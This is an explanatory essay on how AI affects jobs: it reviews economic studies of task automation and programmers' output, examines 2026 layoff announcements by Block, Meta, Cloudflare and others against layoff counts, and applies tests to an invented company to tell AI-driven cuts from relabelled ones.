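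*Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) looks at how easily an employer can separate a task from the rest of a job. In a weak bundle, the employer can cheaply hand the task to AI, which narrows the person's job. In a strong bundle, the tasks depend on each other, so AI helps the worker but can't take over part of the job. Even in a weak bundle, the usual loss of work follows only if demand is sufficiently inelastic, meaning that lower prices don't bring in many more customers.

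In Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, Garicano gives three things that strengthen a bundle of tasks. Customers' needs may be unpredictable, as when a routine call about a bug reveals a much harder problem with the account. Doing one task may also make a person better at another. For example, a radiologist who has talked to the patient reads the scan better. And when several contributions go into one result, somebody has to answer for it if it goes wrong. An accountant who signs an audit carries legal responsibility, which a program can't carry. A bookkeeper's ledger entries, by contrast, are easier to separate.

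Garicano uses these cases to argue against predictions of mass job loss, but one of them is less comforting than he suggests. Websites took over searching for flights and issuing tickets, which were easy to separate from the rest of a travel agent's job. The agents who remained moved into planning expensive trips, and average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. The occupation survived, but its employment is more than 60% below its peak during the dot-com boom.

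Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, in *O-Ring Automation*, consider jobs in which the quality of each task multiplies the value of the others. Suppose an analyst spends half the week collecting data and half advising a client, and does both at a quality of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The result is worth 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Software then takes over the data collection at the same quality. The analyst now spends the whole week on the advice and raises its quality to 0.95, so the result is worth 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. Automating half of the analyst's tasks has made the analyst worth more to the firm.

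The same multiplication can stop a firm from automating at all. If the software collected data at a quality of only 0.6, the result would be worth 0.57, less than the analyst achieved alone. A small improvement in the software could then reverse the decision, which is why Gans and Goldfarb expect automation to come in jumps. The analyst's protection also depends on somebody being willing to pay for better advice. If clients were content with 0.64, the firm could give each analyst more clients and employ fewer analysts.

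Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, shows that a strong bundle can preserve a top job while eliminating the less expert job that used to include the automated task. For example, a lawyer whose assistant drafted routine contracts might now have AI draft them. The lawyer's job would be safe for the reasons Garicano gives, but the assistant would lose theirs.

### What happened inside firms up to 2023

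The most direct test of these ideas uses data from before most companies had generative AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) used the résumés of people who build AI systems to find out what each firm used AI for between 2010 and 2023. They matched those uses to the tasks of the firm's other employees. Firms that adopt AI may differ from others in many ways, so the researchers also used variation that firms didn't choose, which arose because some had long recruited from universities that later produced many AI graduates.

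News coverage of the study often cites a 14% figure. *How artificial intelligence impacts the US labor market*, Murray's summary for MIT Sloan, reports that when AI can do most of the tasks in a job, the share of a company's workers in that job falls by about 14%. When AI affects only a few of the tasks, employment in the job can grow. CCIA's *What Bank Tellers and Radiologists Can Tell Us about Our Job Security* (2026), published by a technology industry association, repeats the figure as a 14% fall in employment.

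Hampole and colleagues found that when a job's average exposure to AI rises by one standard deviation, a common measure of how widely values differ, its share of the firm's workforce falls by about 14.5% over five years. A one-standard-deviation increase in how concentrated that exposure is in a few tasks raises the share by about 7.5%. The 14.5% fall could follow a rise from low to moderate exposure, so it isn't specific to jobs in which AI does most of the tasks.

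An occupation can also shrink as a share of the workforce without losing people. Suppose 100 of a firm's 1,000 employees are analysts, and their share falls by 14.5%, from 10% to 8.55%. If the firm grows by 17%, it still has 100 analysts. Murray reports that firms that greatly increased their use of AI had about 6% higher employment growth over five years. If the example firm grew by 6%, it would have about 91 analysts, nine fewer than before.

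Across the economy these effects largely cancelled out. Firms that adopted AI grew faster, and they employed many people in highly exposed jobs, so the best-paid occupations slightly increased their share of total employment even though their share fell within firms. Business, financial and engineering occupations lost about 2% of their employment share over five years. These effects are much smaller than one might expect from either the 57% or the 14%.

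The study supports Krivkovich and Seth for the kind of AI that companies had before 2023, but it is a weaker guide to the layoffs of 2026. Lawrence Schmidt, one of the researchers, told Murray that generative AI might take on a wider range of tasks and leave people fewer to move to. Exposure would then be less concentrated, and the protective effect on jobs seen in the study would be smaller. Schmidt also thought generative AI might make everyone more productive, and called the outcome "the million-dollar question".

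CCIA's own examples also suggest caution about old evidence. As US banks installed about 400,000 cash machines, the number of bank tellers rose from about 500,000 in the 1980s to nearly 600,000 in 2010, because tellers moved from handing out cash to selling financial products and helping customers. A reader in 2010 could have concluded from thirty years of data that technology doesn't eliminate tellers' jobs. Then mobile banking gave customers less reason to visit a branch, and the number of tellers fell.

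### What AI did to programmers' output

More recent evidence comes from software development, where two 2026 studies show that the savings can look large or small depending on what one counts as output.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before it is merged. The company came close to the target in April 2026. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising as they used it more.

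Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase in pull requests. The added pull requests were larger than before, so developers were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of code changes that developers later had to reverse did not rise. After strict adjustment for other changes at the company over the same months, the gain attributable to AI was smaller, about 50%. It was largest in newer parts of the code and barely visible in the oldest.

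In the formula, doubling output per person gives an s of 50%, and the more careful estimate gives 33%. The company could apparently have merged its old number of changes with a third to a half fewer developers, but its target was to produce more with the engineers it had. He and his colleagues also think the results are closer to an upper limit than to an industry average, because the company was keen on AI and didn't cap what developers spent on it.

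A merged change is still some way from a product that somebody uses. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and measured output at several stages. Commits, the small bundles of changes that developers save as they work, rose by 180% with the full set of AI tools. The number of projects they worked on rose by 50%, and finished releases by only 30%. The staffing figures in the last column apply the formula to those results:

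| What counts as output | Increase per developer | Labour saved per unit | Developers needed for the old output of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | 180% | 64% | 36 |
| Projects | 50% | 33% | 67 |
| Releases | 30% | 23% | 77 |

With AI coding tools, a company would need 77 developers to release as much software as 100 did before, though a manager who judged by commits might think 36 were enough. The researchers attribute the gap to code review and release preparation, which still need people. AI-written code is a poor substitute for human effort at these stages, so much more code achieves little without more human effort.

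Supporters of the CNN argument could fairly cite this study, since it shows a large gain on one task shrinking to a modest gain in finished work. But with a 30% gain, 77 people can still do the work of 100. To keep all 100 people employed, companies would need to release 30% more software and find buyers for it. On four large app marketplaces, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found more new apps but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. If customers don't want more software, even AI's modest gain could lead to job losses. The study leaves out software that companies build for themselves or sell to other businesses, where demand may be stronger, and it measures quality only indirectly.

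### Longer assignments

The argument that AI automates tasks rather than whole jobs is strongest when AI does one task at a time and a person checks each result. AI agents get less supervision. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens when an employer can give AI a chain of steps and check only the final result.

Their example is a data scientist who defines a business question, finds data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. If AI only drafts the report, the data scientist has to do the analysis and check the draft. If AI does everything from finding the data to drafting the report, the data scientist still has only one draft to check, but a mistake at any step spoils the result.

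A simplified version of their reasoning shows how reliability changes the best arrangement. Suppose each of those three middle steps takes a person an hour, or 180 minutes in all. Checking takes 20 minutes, whether the person checks one step or the final report. When a check finds a mistake, AI starts again at no cost, and the person has to check again. The average time the person spends is then:

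| Chance that AI gets each step right | Checking after every step | Checking only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 120 minutes | 160 minutes |
| 70% | 86 minutes | 58 minutes |
| 90% | 67 minutes | 27 minutes |

When AI is right 50% of the time, it is better to keep a person involved at every step. At about 58%, it becomes better to let AI run through all three. AI has improved only gradually, but the person now checks one piece of work instead of three. Demirer, Horton and colleagues therefore expect companies to see little change for a while as AI improves, and then to reorganise the work suddenly. They found some signs of chaining in existing data. AI tends to do adjacent steps, and it is more likely to do a given step if it also does the neighbouring ones.

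In April, ZDNET's *New MIT jobs report* (2026) described research in which AI could reach success rates of 80% to 95% on most of the tasks studied by 2029, at a minimally sufficient quality. The difference between 80% and 95% matters more when tasks are chained together. In a chain of five steps with no check in between, the chance that every step is right rises from about one in three at 80% reliability to better than three in four at 95%. The research presents the change as a gradual "rising tide", but if employers chain tasks together, steady improvement in AI could still change staffing abruptly.

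Checking code is the part of the job that the CNN article most clearly reserves for people, but they may not keep all of it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI wrote around 90% of pull requests by April 2026, and each reviewer had about twice as many to check. Automated review soon covered more changes than human review did, and human reviewers increasingly approved work without comment. The rate of reversed changes stayed flat, so there was no obvious harm to the company. Sridharan's account of an engineer who recognises good code fairly describes the job in early 2026, but companies have started to automate that task too.

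Longer assignments also weaken Seth's argument about the four colleagues. In that example, the firm couldn't dismiss its recruiter because the other three didn't know how to recruit. If an agent can search for candidates, compare them and arrange interviews, the payroll clerk may need only enough skill to check the shortlist and talk to the finalists. Demirer, Horton and colleagues note that when AI absorbs steps, it can remove much of the skill from what remains, which makes it cheaper to combine jobs. They add that AI can also make it cheaper to divide work among specialists, so they don't predict whether jobs will become broader or narrower. A firm that chose to combine jobs could cut one of the four after AI took over a quarter of each.

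## Reading what companies said when they announced cuts

Calculations based on tasks can show whether a cut is plausible, but not why a company made it. The best place to start is with the company's own statements, which usually include a message to staff, a letter or call for investors, and a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of listed companies.

If a company says "AI now handles our invoices", its staff and customers could check the claim, whereas "AI will transform how we work" is a forecast. Some companies give figures for how much their staff use AI, which are easy to mistake for measures of what AI achieves. Few name the jobs they no longer need, although readers would learn most from that.

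### Block's several explanations

Block, which owns the payment services Square and Cash App, announced on 26 February 2026 that it would cut more than 4,000 of its roughly 10,000 employees. In a letter to shareholders quoted by Payments Dive, chief executive Jack Dorsey wrote that "intelligence tools" had changed what it means to run a company, that "a significantly smaller team" with such tools could "do more and do it better", and that Block was already seeing this internally. Dorsey was describing a smaller-team cut made with AI tools already in use.

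Block was much vaguer in its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), filed with the SEC the same day. It wrote that it wanted to "better align our organizational structure with our operating model and strategic priorities". It mentioned AI only among the risks, where it warned that the benefits of AI tools might differ from what it expected. Anyone who cites AI as Block's reason therefore has to rely on Dorsey's letter, which Block attached as an exhibit but did not legally "file". That exempts the letter from one kind of liability for misleading statements. Companies often treat results letters this way, and other rules against misleading investors still apply, so this doesn't show that Dorsey was insincere.

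In *Block’s CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months* (Estrada, 2026), chief financial officer Amrita Ahuja said engineers' productivity had risen 40% since September, helped by goose, an AI agent that Block built. By the formula in the previous section, a 40% rise in output per person saves 29% of the labour. Block also expected its gross profit, which is revenue minus the direct cost of providing its services, to grow 18% in 2026. If the amount of work grew as fast, the productivity gain would justify a cut of about 16%. Block would need output per person to almost double to do that work with 40% fewer staff, and the gain Ahuja reported covers only engineers.

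Ahuja told people who suspected that Block had simply hired too many people to "look at the data". Gross profit per employee had stayed near $500,000 through the years of fast hiring, then reached $750,000 in 2024 and $1 million in 2025. Block expected about $2 million in 2026. That forecast is weak evidence, because a company that keeps six of every ten employees while its gross profit grows 18% will nearly double the figure with or without AI. The earlier rise is better evidence, but Block had also been cutting jobs and expanding its lending, and both would raise gross profit per employee without AI.

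Block did over-hire. It employed 13,000 people by late 2023 and, as The Decoder points out, capped its headcount at 12,000 that November, long before it blamed AI for job cuts. Dorsey admitted that Block had over-hired during the pandemic, partly by building separate organisations for Square and Cash App, but said it had corrected this in 2024. On 7 February, less than three weeks before the letter, Fortune (2026) reported that up to 10% of the staff could lose their jobs in an efficiency drive. If Block included those cuts in the larger one, about a quarter of the 4,000 job losses originated in that drive.

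Dorsey's later remarks make the cut look partly anticipatory. On a podcast that Fortune (2026) covered in April, he said he wanted "to be ahead of it" and did not want to make the same cut later with "our backs against a wall". Ahuja also spoke of where she and Dorsey believed the world was heading. She acknowledged that the remaining employees would have to do more work in the near term, which suggests that software was not yet doing everything the laid-off employees had done.

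Some Block employees rejected the AI explanation. In Guardian interviews relayed by HRD's *Inside Block's major lay-off*, an employee identified as John, who helps colleagues use the AI tools, said about 95% of AI-generated code still needed human changes. Another called the layoffs "posturing for the market". Gizmodo's *The Curious Case of the Block ‘AI Layoffs’* reports that Naoko Takeda, a data scientist who chose to leave, also disputed Dorsey's account. Zamost, a former employee, titled an essay *I Worked for Block. Its AI Job Cuts Aren’t What They Seem*.

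AI can save time even if John's figure is right. If a programmer can correct a draft in an hour and would have needed three to write it, AI has saved two hours even though every draft needs changes. The figure is evidence against AI replacing jobs, since somebody still has to make the corrections.

### Coinbase and Cloudflare

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, announced on 5 May that it would cut about 14% of its staff. *Coinbase cuts 14% of staff as it navigates downturn* (2026), published by The Block, a crypto news site unconnected with Dorsey's company, puts this at about 680 people. Chief executive Brian Armstrong said that with AI, engineers could "ship in days what used to take a team weeks". He also said the business was volatile from quarter to quarter.

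Armstrong was unusually specific about whom Coinbase no longer wanted. Fortune (2026) reported in May that the company was replacing "pure managers" with "player-coaches", who supervise colleagues and also do the work themselves. Coinbase also planned small "AI-native pods", including some in which one person directs AI agents that do the work of engineers, designers and product managers.

Armstrong's remark about engineers is consistent with layoffs meant to make teams smaller, but the pods were still a plan. The cryptocurrency downturn might have led to some layoffs even without AI. Armstrong mentioned the downturn openly, so it would be unfair to call these "relabelled layoffs", but a headline that mentions only AI would leave out part of the explanation.

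Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, announced its cut on 7 May, the day Challenger published the April report. Co-founders Prince and Zatlyn told staff in an email titled *Building for the future* that more than 1,100 people would leave. That was about a fifth of the company's 5,156 full-time employees, according to NDTV. They also wrote that Cloudflare's use of AI had risen by more than 600% in three months.

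A 600% rise means employees use AI seven times as often, but it doesn't measure whether the tool saves them work. An employee who went from one AI session a week to seven would show the same rise even if the sessions wasted time. The amount of use also depends on the starting level. Prince and Zatlyn wrote that employees ran "thousands" of agent sessions a day, which could be one or two each in a company of about 5,000 people.

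Miami Herald's *Cloudflare CEO shares explosive 600% AI growth data in just three months* reported that Cloudflare's management claimed productivity gains of "two, ten, even 100 times" for some roles. Gains of that size can't have been typical, because if most roles had become even twice as productive, Cloudflare could have kept its output steady with half its staff. Doing the same work with about a fifth fewer people requires output per person to rise by only about 27%.

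In their email, Prince and Zatlyn denied that the layoffs were a cost-cutting exercise or a judgement on anyone's performance. They did not say which roles were cut. They wrote that the way Cloudflare works "has fundamentally changed", which describes the present, and that they were "reimagining every internal process, team, and role", which had yet to happen. The email therefore supports reading the layoffs as a smaller-team cut that was partly anticipatory. If their denial is true, the layoffs were not a budget-shift cut.

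Investors reacted in opposite ways to the two similar stories. Block's shares rose more than 20% in early trading, according to Kurtenbach (2026), while NDTV reported that Cloudflare's fell more than 14% after hours, although its results had beaten expectations.

### Meta's investments and Amazon's layers

Meta told staff on 23 April that it would lay off about 8,000 people, or 10% of its workforce, on 20 May and leave 6,000 open roles unfilled. NPR's *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff* (2026) quotes the memo from Janelle Gale, the chief people officer, who said the cuts were meant to make the company run more efficiently and to "offset the other investments we're making". Bloomberg's *Meta Tells Staff It Will Cut 10% of Jobs* (2026) identified those investments as AI. Susan Li, the chief financial officer, repeated the point on an earnings call six days later and added that a leaner company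 could move faster.

Gale did not claim in that passage that AI could do the laid-off employees' work, so her wording supports reading the layoffs as a budget-shift cut. But Meta planned at least $125 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta First Asked Employees to Work From Home*, and the layoffs would cover little of it. Even if each of the 8,000 employees cost Meta $500,000 a year, the company would save $4 billion a year, or about 3% of that spending. Engineering and product teams lost the most people when Meta carried out the cuts in May.

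Snap, which runs Snapchat, gave several explanations in one announcement. On 15 April it said it would cut 16% of its staff and close more than 300 open roles. Its chief executive, Evan Spiegel, wrote of "tough choices to prioritize the investments" that would create long-term value, savings of more than $500 million a year and a clearer path to profit. He added that AI would reduce repetitive work (HR Dive, 2026). The savings could pay for AI or reduce Snap's losses, and Spiegel's remark about repetitive work was a forecast.

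Amazon has changed its account over time. Herrera (2026), in *AI is changing work faster than the data can keep up*, recalls that Andy Jassy, the chief executive, said in mid-2025 that AI would lead to a smaller workforce. Amazon then cut about 30,000 jobs in two rounds, in October 2025 and January 2026. By February Jassy was saying that AI could ultimately create jobs, and he has presented the layoffs as a way to flatten the organisation. An Amazon spokesperson told Herrera that AI was not the reason for most of the layoffs, but AI could still have caused almost half of them.

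Amazon and Coinbase both cut layers of management, but Coinbase's Armstrong linked this to AI and Amazon's Jassy largely did not. A company can remove layers without AI by giving each manager more people to supervise. To show that AI made the cuts possible, the company would have to explain which part of the managers' work software now does, such as compiling progress reports. Armstrong's player-coaches still supervise people, so AI has not taken over that part of the job.

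The table sets these cases side by side, together with Procter & Gamble's plan from November.

| Company and date | Size of cut | Claim about AI | Roles named | Other reasons | Closest meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, October 2025 and January 2026 | About 30,000 | Not the reason for most of the layoffs | Layers of management | Flatter organisation | Mostly not an AI layoff, by its own account |
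| Block, 26 February 2026 | More than 4,000 (over 40%) | A much smaller team with AI tools can do more | None in the SEC filing | Fit between structure and strategy | Smaller-team cut, partly anticipatory |
| Meta, 23 April 2026 | About 8,000 (10%), plus 6,000 open roles | Savings offset "other investments" | Engineering and product teams hit hardest, according to press reports | Efficiency and speed | Budget-shift cut |
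| Coinbase, 5 May 2026 | About 680 (14%) | Engineers do in days what took a team weeks | "Pure managers" | Volatile business, flatter structure | Smaller-team cut alongside a downturn |
| Cloudflare, 7 May 2026 | More than 1,100 (about 21%) | AI use up 600% in three months | None | None; it denied cutting costs | Smaller-team cut, partly anticipatory |
| Procter & Gamble, November 2026 | 20% to 30% of product-supply staff by 2030 | None in Challenger's summary | Product supply | None in Challenger's summary | Anticipatory cut, if AI is the reason |

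None of these companies clearly described job replacement, but it may still have happened. A company can hide a few replaced jobs in a large restructuring, and companies have little reason to explain their layoffs role by role in public.

### Which announcements were in the April figure

The cuts at Block, Coinbase and Cloudflare should not be among April's 21,490. Challenger counts cuts in the month a company announces them, and Block announced its cut in February and the other two in May. A reader could easily assume that they were included because Eadicicco mentioned all three companies in the same article as the April count.

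Challenger, Gray & Christmas did not name the employers behind that figure in its April report. Comparing the size of known announcements with each month's AI count shows what share of the count they could account for. Most of the announcements below come from NerdWallet's *Meta to Cut 10% of Workforce in Latest AI-Driven Tech Layoffs* (2026). Several are worldwide figures, and Challenger may have counted only the American cuts, so the shares are upper estimates.

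| Month | AI-attributed cuts | Announcements that month | What the sizes imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 31,039 | Amazon, 14,000 | The AI count could include all of them |
| January 2026 | 7,624 | Amazon, 16,000 | The AI count can't include even half of them |
| February 2026 | 4,680 | Block, about 4,000 | Up to 85% of the AI count |
| March 2026 | 15,341 | Dell, nearly 11,000; Atlassian, 1,600 | Up to 82% of the AI count |
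| April 2026 | 21,490 | Oracle, 30,000; Meta, 8,000 | The Oracle figure alone exceeds the AI count |
| May 2026 | 38,579 | Cloudflare, 1,100; Coinbase, 680 | Up to 5% of the AI count |

February is the clearest example of one employer accounting for most of a month's AI count. Dorsey's letter was so explicit about AI that Challenger very probably listed Block's cut under that heading. Without those 4,000 jobs, the month's AI count would have been about 680, and AI's share of all announced cuts would have been 2% instead of 10%.

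Challenger cannot have recorded NerdWallet's figure of 30,000 Oracle cuts in April, because adding Meta's 8,000 gives 38,000, and Challenger counted only 33,361 cuts in the whole technology sector. Either it included only some of Oracle's cuts or the 30,000 is too high. Herrera refers to Oracle's layoffs over the past year only as "thousands", and reports that the company tied them to AI in a June filing. Some of them may well be in April's AI count, but we cannot tell how many.

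Microsoft probably accounts for most of the 9,295 buyouts that Challenger counted in April. The American Bazaar (2026) reported that the company offered voluntary retirement to about 8,750 US employees that month. Microsoft was spending heavily on AI at the time. If its reason was the same as Meta's, two budget-shift cuts of similar size ended up under different headings because Meta dismissed people and Microsoft paid them to leave.

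This also makes it likely that Meta's cut was in the AI count. If Challenger included the Microsoft and Meta figures in full, there were 16,611 other technology cuts in April. Unless Meta's cuts were counted under AI, at least 4,879 of the month's AI-attributed cuts must then have come from other industries. Chemical companies, which mostly cited AI, could have supplied only part of these. HR Dive gives their 4,975 cuts as April's, but that number covers January to April.

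If Meta's 8,000 job cuts were in the AI count, they made up 37% of it. Without them, the count would have been 13,490, and AI would have come second to closings (14,782). So AI's place as the leading reason for job cuts in April may have depended on one memo, in which Meta talked about paying for investments.

The layoffs CNN cited at Coinbase and Cloudflare were among the most talked-about of the spring, but they have little effect on the count. The two companies together announced about 1,800 cuts in May, compared with 38,579 attributed to AI that month. Larger employers account for far more of that total.

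November may be another month in which one company accounted for most of the AI cuts. Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 14,503 more cuts in consumer products that month than a year earlier. In Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, it counted 15,790 cuts, 14,410 more than a year earlier. The two increases are so similar that Challenger probably recorded around 14,500 cuts for Procter & Gamble's plan alone. If it filed them under AI, they made up more than two-thirds of the 20,992 AI cuts it counted that month.

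Insurers announced another 5,711 cuts in November, more than in any other month on record, including November 2008, during the financial crisis. With the 14,500, that makes about 20,200, close to the whole AI count. The match may be a coincidence, since technology companies also cited AI that month and some insurers may have had other reasons. But it shows that a few companies could make AI layoffs appear to be spreading through the economy.

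### What happened at Block afterwards

Within a few weeks of the February announcement, Block had rehired about four of the 4,000 people it had dismissed, according to Business Today's *Jack Dorsey-led Block rehires a few laid-off employees* (2026). One said the company had blamed a clerical error. Four rehires are too few to suggest that Block regretted the cut. Ahuja had also said in March that Block would keep hiring in sales and AI engineering, so new vacancies there would not be a reversal either.

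By August, Dorsey was telling other companies to follow Block's example. *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services* (Adams, 2026) reported his claim that Block was developing and releasing products faster with nearly half its staff gone. The company's results did not contradict him. *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth* (Shaju and Srivastava, 2026) reported that third-quarter gross profit was 22% higher than a year earlier and that Block had raised its forecast for the year.

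The results show that Block could grow with far fewer people, which is evidence against the idea that it had cut more than it could manage. But this doesn't establish that AI made the growth possible, because an overstaffed company would also do well after a large cut. Adjusted operating income nearly doubled, from $480 million to $923 million. Block expects the February layoffs to save $800 million to $900 million a year, or about $200 million to $225 million a quarter, so lower staff costs could explain about half of the increase. Losses on loans, transactions and other money owed by consumers also rose, by 66% to $602 million, which Shaju and Srivastava link to growth in lending.

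Block cut more jobs the day after it published those results, although Dorsey had argued in February that one large layoff was better because repeated rounds are "destructive to morale". Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again* relays a Business Insider report that on 4 November the company told staff in customer operations, risk operations, and learning and content operations that it was eliminating roles. Block did not disclose how many. Its internal message mentioned "using better tools to handle routine tasks" so that employees could concentrate on more complex work, but did not mention AI by name.

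This message comes closer to describing task automation than anything in the February letter that Block's executives publicised, because it names the departments and the kind of work that the tools would take over. But Block didn't publish a number of job cuts, so Challenger would have had nothing to count. Even if Block had given a number, Challenger might not have listed the cut under AI.

On 5 December, Qué!'s *Jack Dorsey despidos* (2026) reported that Dorsey had given another reason for the 4,000 dismissals. He said that Block's chain of command had slowed the flow of information and that he wanted a company with fewer bosses. Jassy had said much the same about Amazon's layoffs, most of which Amazon did not attribute to AI.

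## Testing whether a layoff blamed on AI had another cause

Jack Dorsey gave one reason for a layoff in February and another in December. When a chief executive's explanation changes like this, readers need evidence that doesn't depend on what the company says, such as which software it was running, how fast it had hired and how profitable it was. This evidence matters most when somebody suspects that the company blamed AI for a layoff that had another cause.

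### Who says that companies relabel layoffs

Sam Altman made the best-known accusation in February 2026, when he told CNBC-TV18 at a summit in India that some companies were "blaming AI for layoffs that they would otherwise do". He said he didn't know what percentage, and in the same sentence he said that AI was also displacing some workers. He gave no data, and his company sells the technology that employers are blaming. Fortune published Rogelberg's article about the remark on 19 February and ran it again on 3 May, four days before the April Challenger report came out, so readers could easily mistake his remark for a comment on figures that he had not seen.

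His wording does set a clear standard, though. A layoff is relabelled if the company would have made it without AI.

The consultancy Oxford Economics had made a similar accusation in a briefing on 7 January. It suspected some firms of trying to "dress up layoffs as a good news story", a remark that NewsNation's *AI isn't behind most layoffs* attributes to Ben May, the consultancy's director of global macro research. *AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the motive the briefing gave, that blaming AI "conveys a more positive message to investors" than admitting to weak demand or overhiring.

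Many companies hired too fast during the pandemic or now face slow sales. They may blame layoffs on AI instead, because either of those reasons would worry investors, while AI sounds like progress, and outsiders can rarely check which reason is true. If AI were doing the work of large numbers of dismissed people, output per remaining worker should be much higher. Oxford Economics' *Evidence of an AI-driven shakeup of job markets is patchy* (2026) found that productivity growth generally wasn't accelerating, though it added that this could change quickly.

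The productivity argument counts against claims of mass replacement, but it can't show whether AI caused a particular layoff. US employers have roughly 160 million people on their payrolls and attributed about 55,000 job cuts to AI in 2025. Even if software had taken over all the work of those 55,000 jobs, output per worker would have risen by about 0.03%, far too little to notice in national statistics.

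Part of the January argument is also out of date. Oxford Economics used Challenger data for the first eleven months of 2025, when employers cited AI for 4.5% of cuts and economic conditions for more than four times as many. AI's share for the same months of 2026 was 21%. Sceptics can no longer argue that employers rarely cite AI, but they can argue that employers have learned to give it as a reason.

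Several academics and analysts also suspect that companies are blaming AI for layoffs that had other causes. Martha Gimbel, who runs the Yale Budget Lab, told Rogelberg that companies were using AI to explain shrinking margins and revenue. In February Fortune (2026) reported her view that blaming AI spares chief executives from telling investors that they have struggled with tariffs, lower immigration and uncertain policy. Carl-Benedikt Frey of the Oxford Internet Institute told the Financial Times in August that he had seen no compelling evidence that these firms were automating much work (reprinted in The Irish Times, 2026). He thought many of the announcements were meant to impress investors.

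In its coverage of the April figures, CBS News mentioned unnamed sceptics who question whether AI is the *sole* cause of layoffs. That is a much weaker claim than Altman's, because AI can be the main cause without being the only one.

### Seven tests on an invented company

Larkhill, an invented company with 2,000 employees, sells booking software to hotels. In April 2026 it lays off 300 people: 120 of its 400 customer support agents, 100 of its 350 salespeople and 80 of its engineers. It announces that AI is transforming how the company works.

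**Was the AI system in use before the cut?** Larkhill's support chatbot went live in September 2025, early enough to have reduced the need for agents by April. But Larkhill only signed the contract for its AI sales tool in March and won't have it until autumn, so AI can't yet be doing the salespeople's work. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at Wharton, told Lichtenberg that headlines often attribute layoffs to AI when the company's own words amount to "We expect that AI will cover this work."

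If a company started using its AI system after the layoff, AI had not replaced anyone when the company made the cut. An earlier start date is less conclusive, because companies often buy software that few people use. In Eudia's *Mass Layoffs Are Scary*, a repost of a November 2025 New York Times article, Amazon employees said that adoption varied across teams.

**Do the roles match what the system does?** The chatbot answers a quarter of customers' questions, but these are the easy ones, such as how to reset a password, and they took up only 15% of the agents' time. It therefore saves the work of 60 of the 400 agents, which is too few to justify cutting 100.

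All 80 engineers worked on an app for travellers that Larkhill is closing. Every engineer in the company has the same AI coding tool, so the tool doesn't explain why Larkhill laid off these 80. Meta's cut of about 1,000 jobs in January was similar. Those jobs were in its metaverse division, which builds virtual worlds, and The Irish Times reported that Meta was moving the money to AI devices.

A mismatch like this is good evidence of another cause, but it isn't conclusive. Without AI, Larkhill might have moved the 80 engineers to other products. If the coding tool has made the other teams so productive that they have no vacancies, AI is part of the reason the engineers lost their jobs.

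**Did the firm over-hire between 2020 and 2022?** In the US, listed companies publish their headcount and revenue every year, so readers can often check this themselves. Larkhill's figures are:

| Year | Employees | Revenue | Revenue per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,200 | $240 million | $200,000 |
| 2022 | 2,200 | $330 million | $150,000 |
| 2025 | 2,000 | $360 million | $180,000 |

To get back to its 2019 ratio, Larkhill would need 1,800 people, 200 fewer than it has. But US prices rose by about a quarter over those years. Adjusted for that, the 2019 ratio is $250,000, and Larkhill has 560 people too many. The test is good at detecting slack but poor at measuring it. It also doesn't explain why the layoffs came when they did, because Larkhill kept most of these people for more than three years after the hiring boom.

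**Were sales or margins falling?** Larkhill's revenue grew by only 2% in 2025, and its operating margin, the share of revenue left after running costs, fell from 14% to 6%. On revenue of $360 million, that drop is about $29 million a year. If each of the 300 people cost $120,000 a year, the layoff saves $36 million a year, more than enough to restore the margin.

Weak profits give a company a motive to cut jobs whether or not AI can do the work. The causes of weak profits can be particular to an industry. For example, Challenger, Gray & Christmas noted in its report on the April cuts that pharmaceutical companies typically lay people off when patents expire. A drug company that cites AI in the year it loses a major patent therefore deserves a closer look.

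**Was AI spending rising?** Larkhill's AI computing bill rose from $4 million to $22 million. The extra $18 million equals the cost of 150 employees and accounts for five of the eight percentage points its margin lost. Most of the squeeze therefore came from AI spending, not from slow sales as the previous test alone would suggest. Rising AI spending suggests a budget-shift cut, although a company could also be spending more because its AI works well.

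**Did the work move to contractors or abroad?** In July a contractor in Manila advertises 40 jobs answering questions from Larkhill's customers. Somebody still has to do that work, so AI did not eliminate it. An outsider is most likely to find evidence of such a move in job advertisements and contractors' announcements. But a company can move work quietly, so finding nothing doesn't mean the work stayed.

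One test is whether the company refills the jobs. By December, Larkhill has re-advertised 30 of the 100 sales jobs because the new tool is late. Re-advertising a job is strong evidence that the company still needs the work done. The other 70 are harder to interpret, because a company would leave them empty whether AI was doing the work or sales were weak.

The results suggest this breakdown:

| People cut | Number | Likeliest explanation |
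|---|---|---|
| Support agents whose work the chatbot does | 60 | Smaller-team cut |
| Support agents whose work moved to Manila | 40 | Relabelled layoff |
| Remaining support agents | 20 | Budget-shift cut; customers wait longer |
| Engineers on the closed app | 80 | Relabelled layoff |
| Salespeople | 100 | Anticipatory cut, partly reversed, which also helped to pay for AI |

AI was doing the work of 60 of the 300 people laid off, or 20%. It was a real cause of another 120 layoffs, because Larkhill was paying for AI or waiting for it. The other 120 people would probably have lost their jobs anyway. Challenger would most likely record all 300 layoffs under AI, and a sceptic who found the Manila advertisements might dismiss them all as AI washing.

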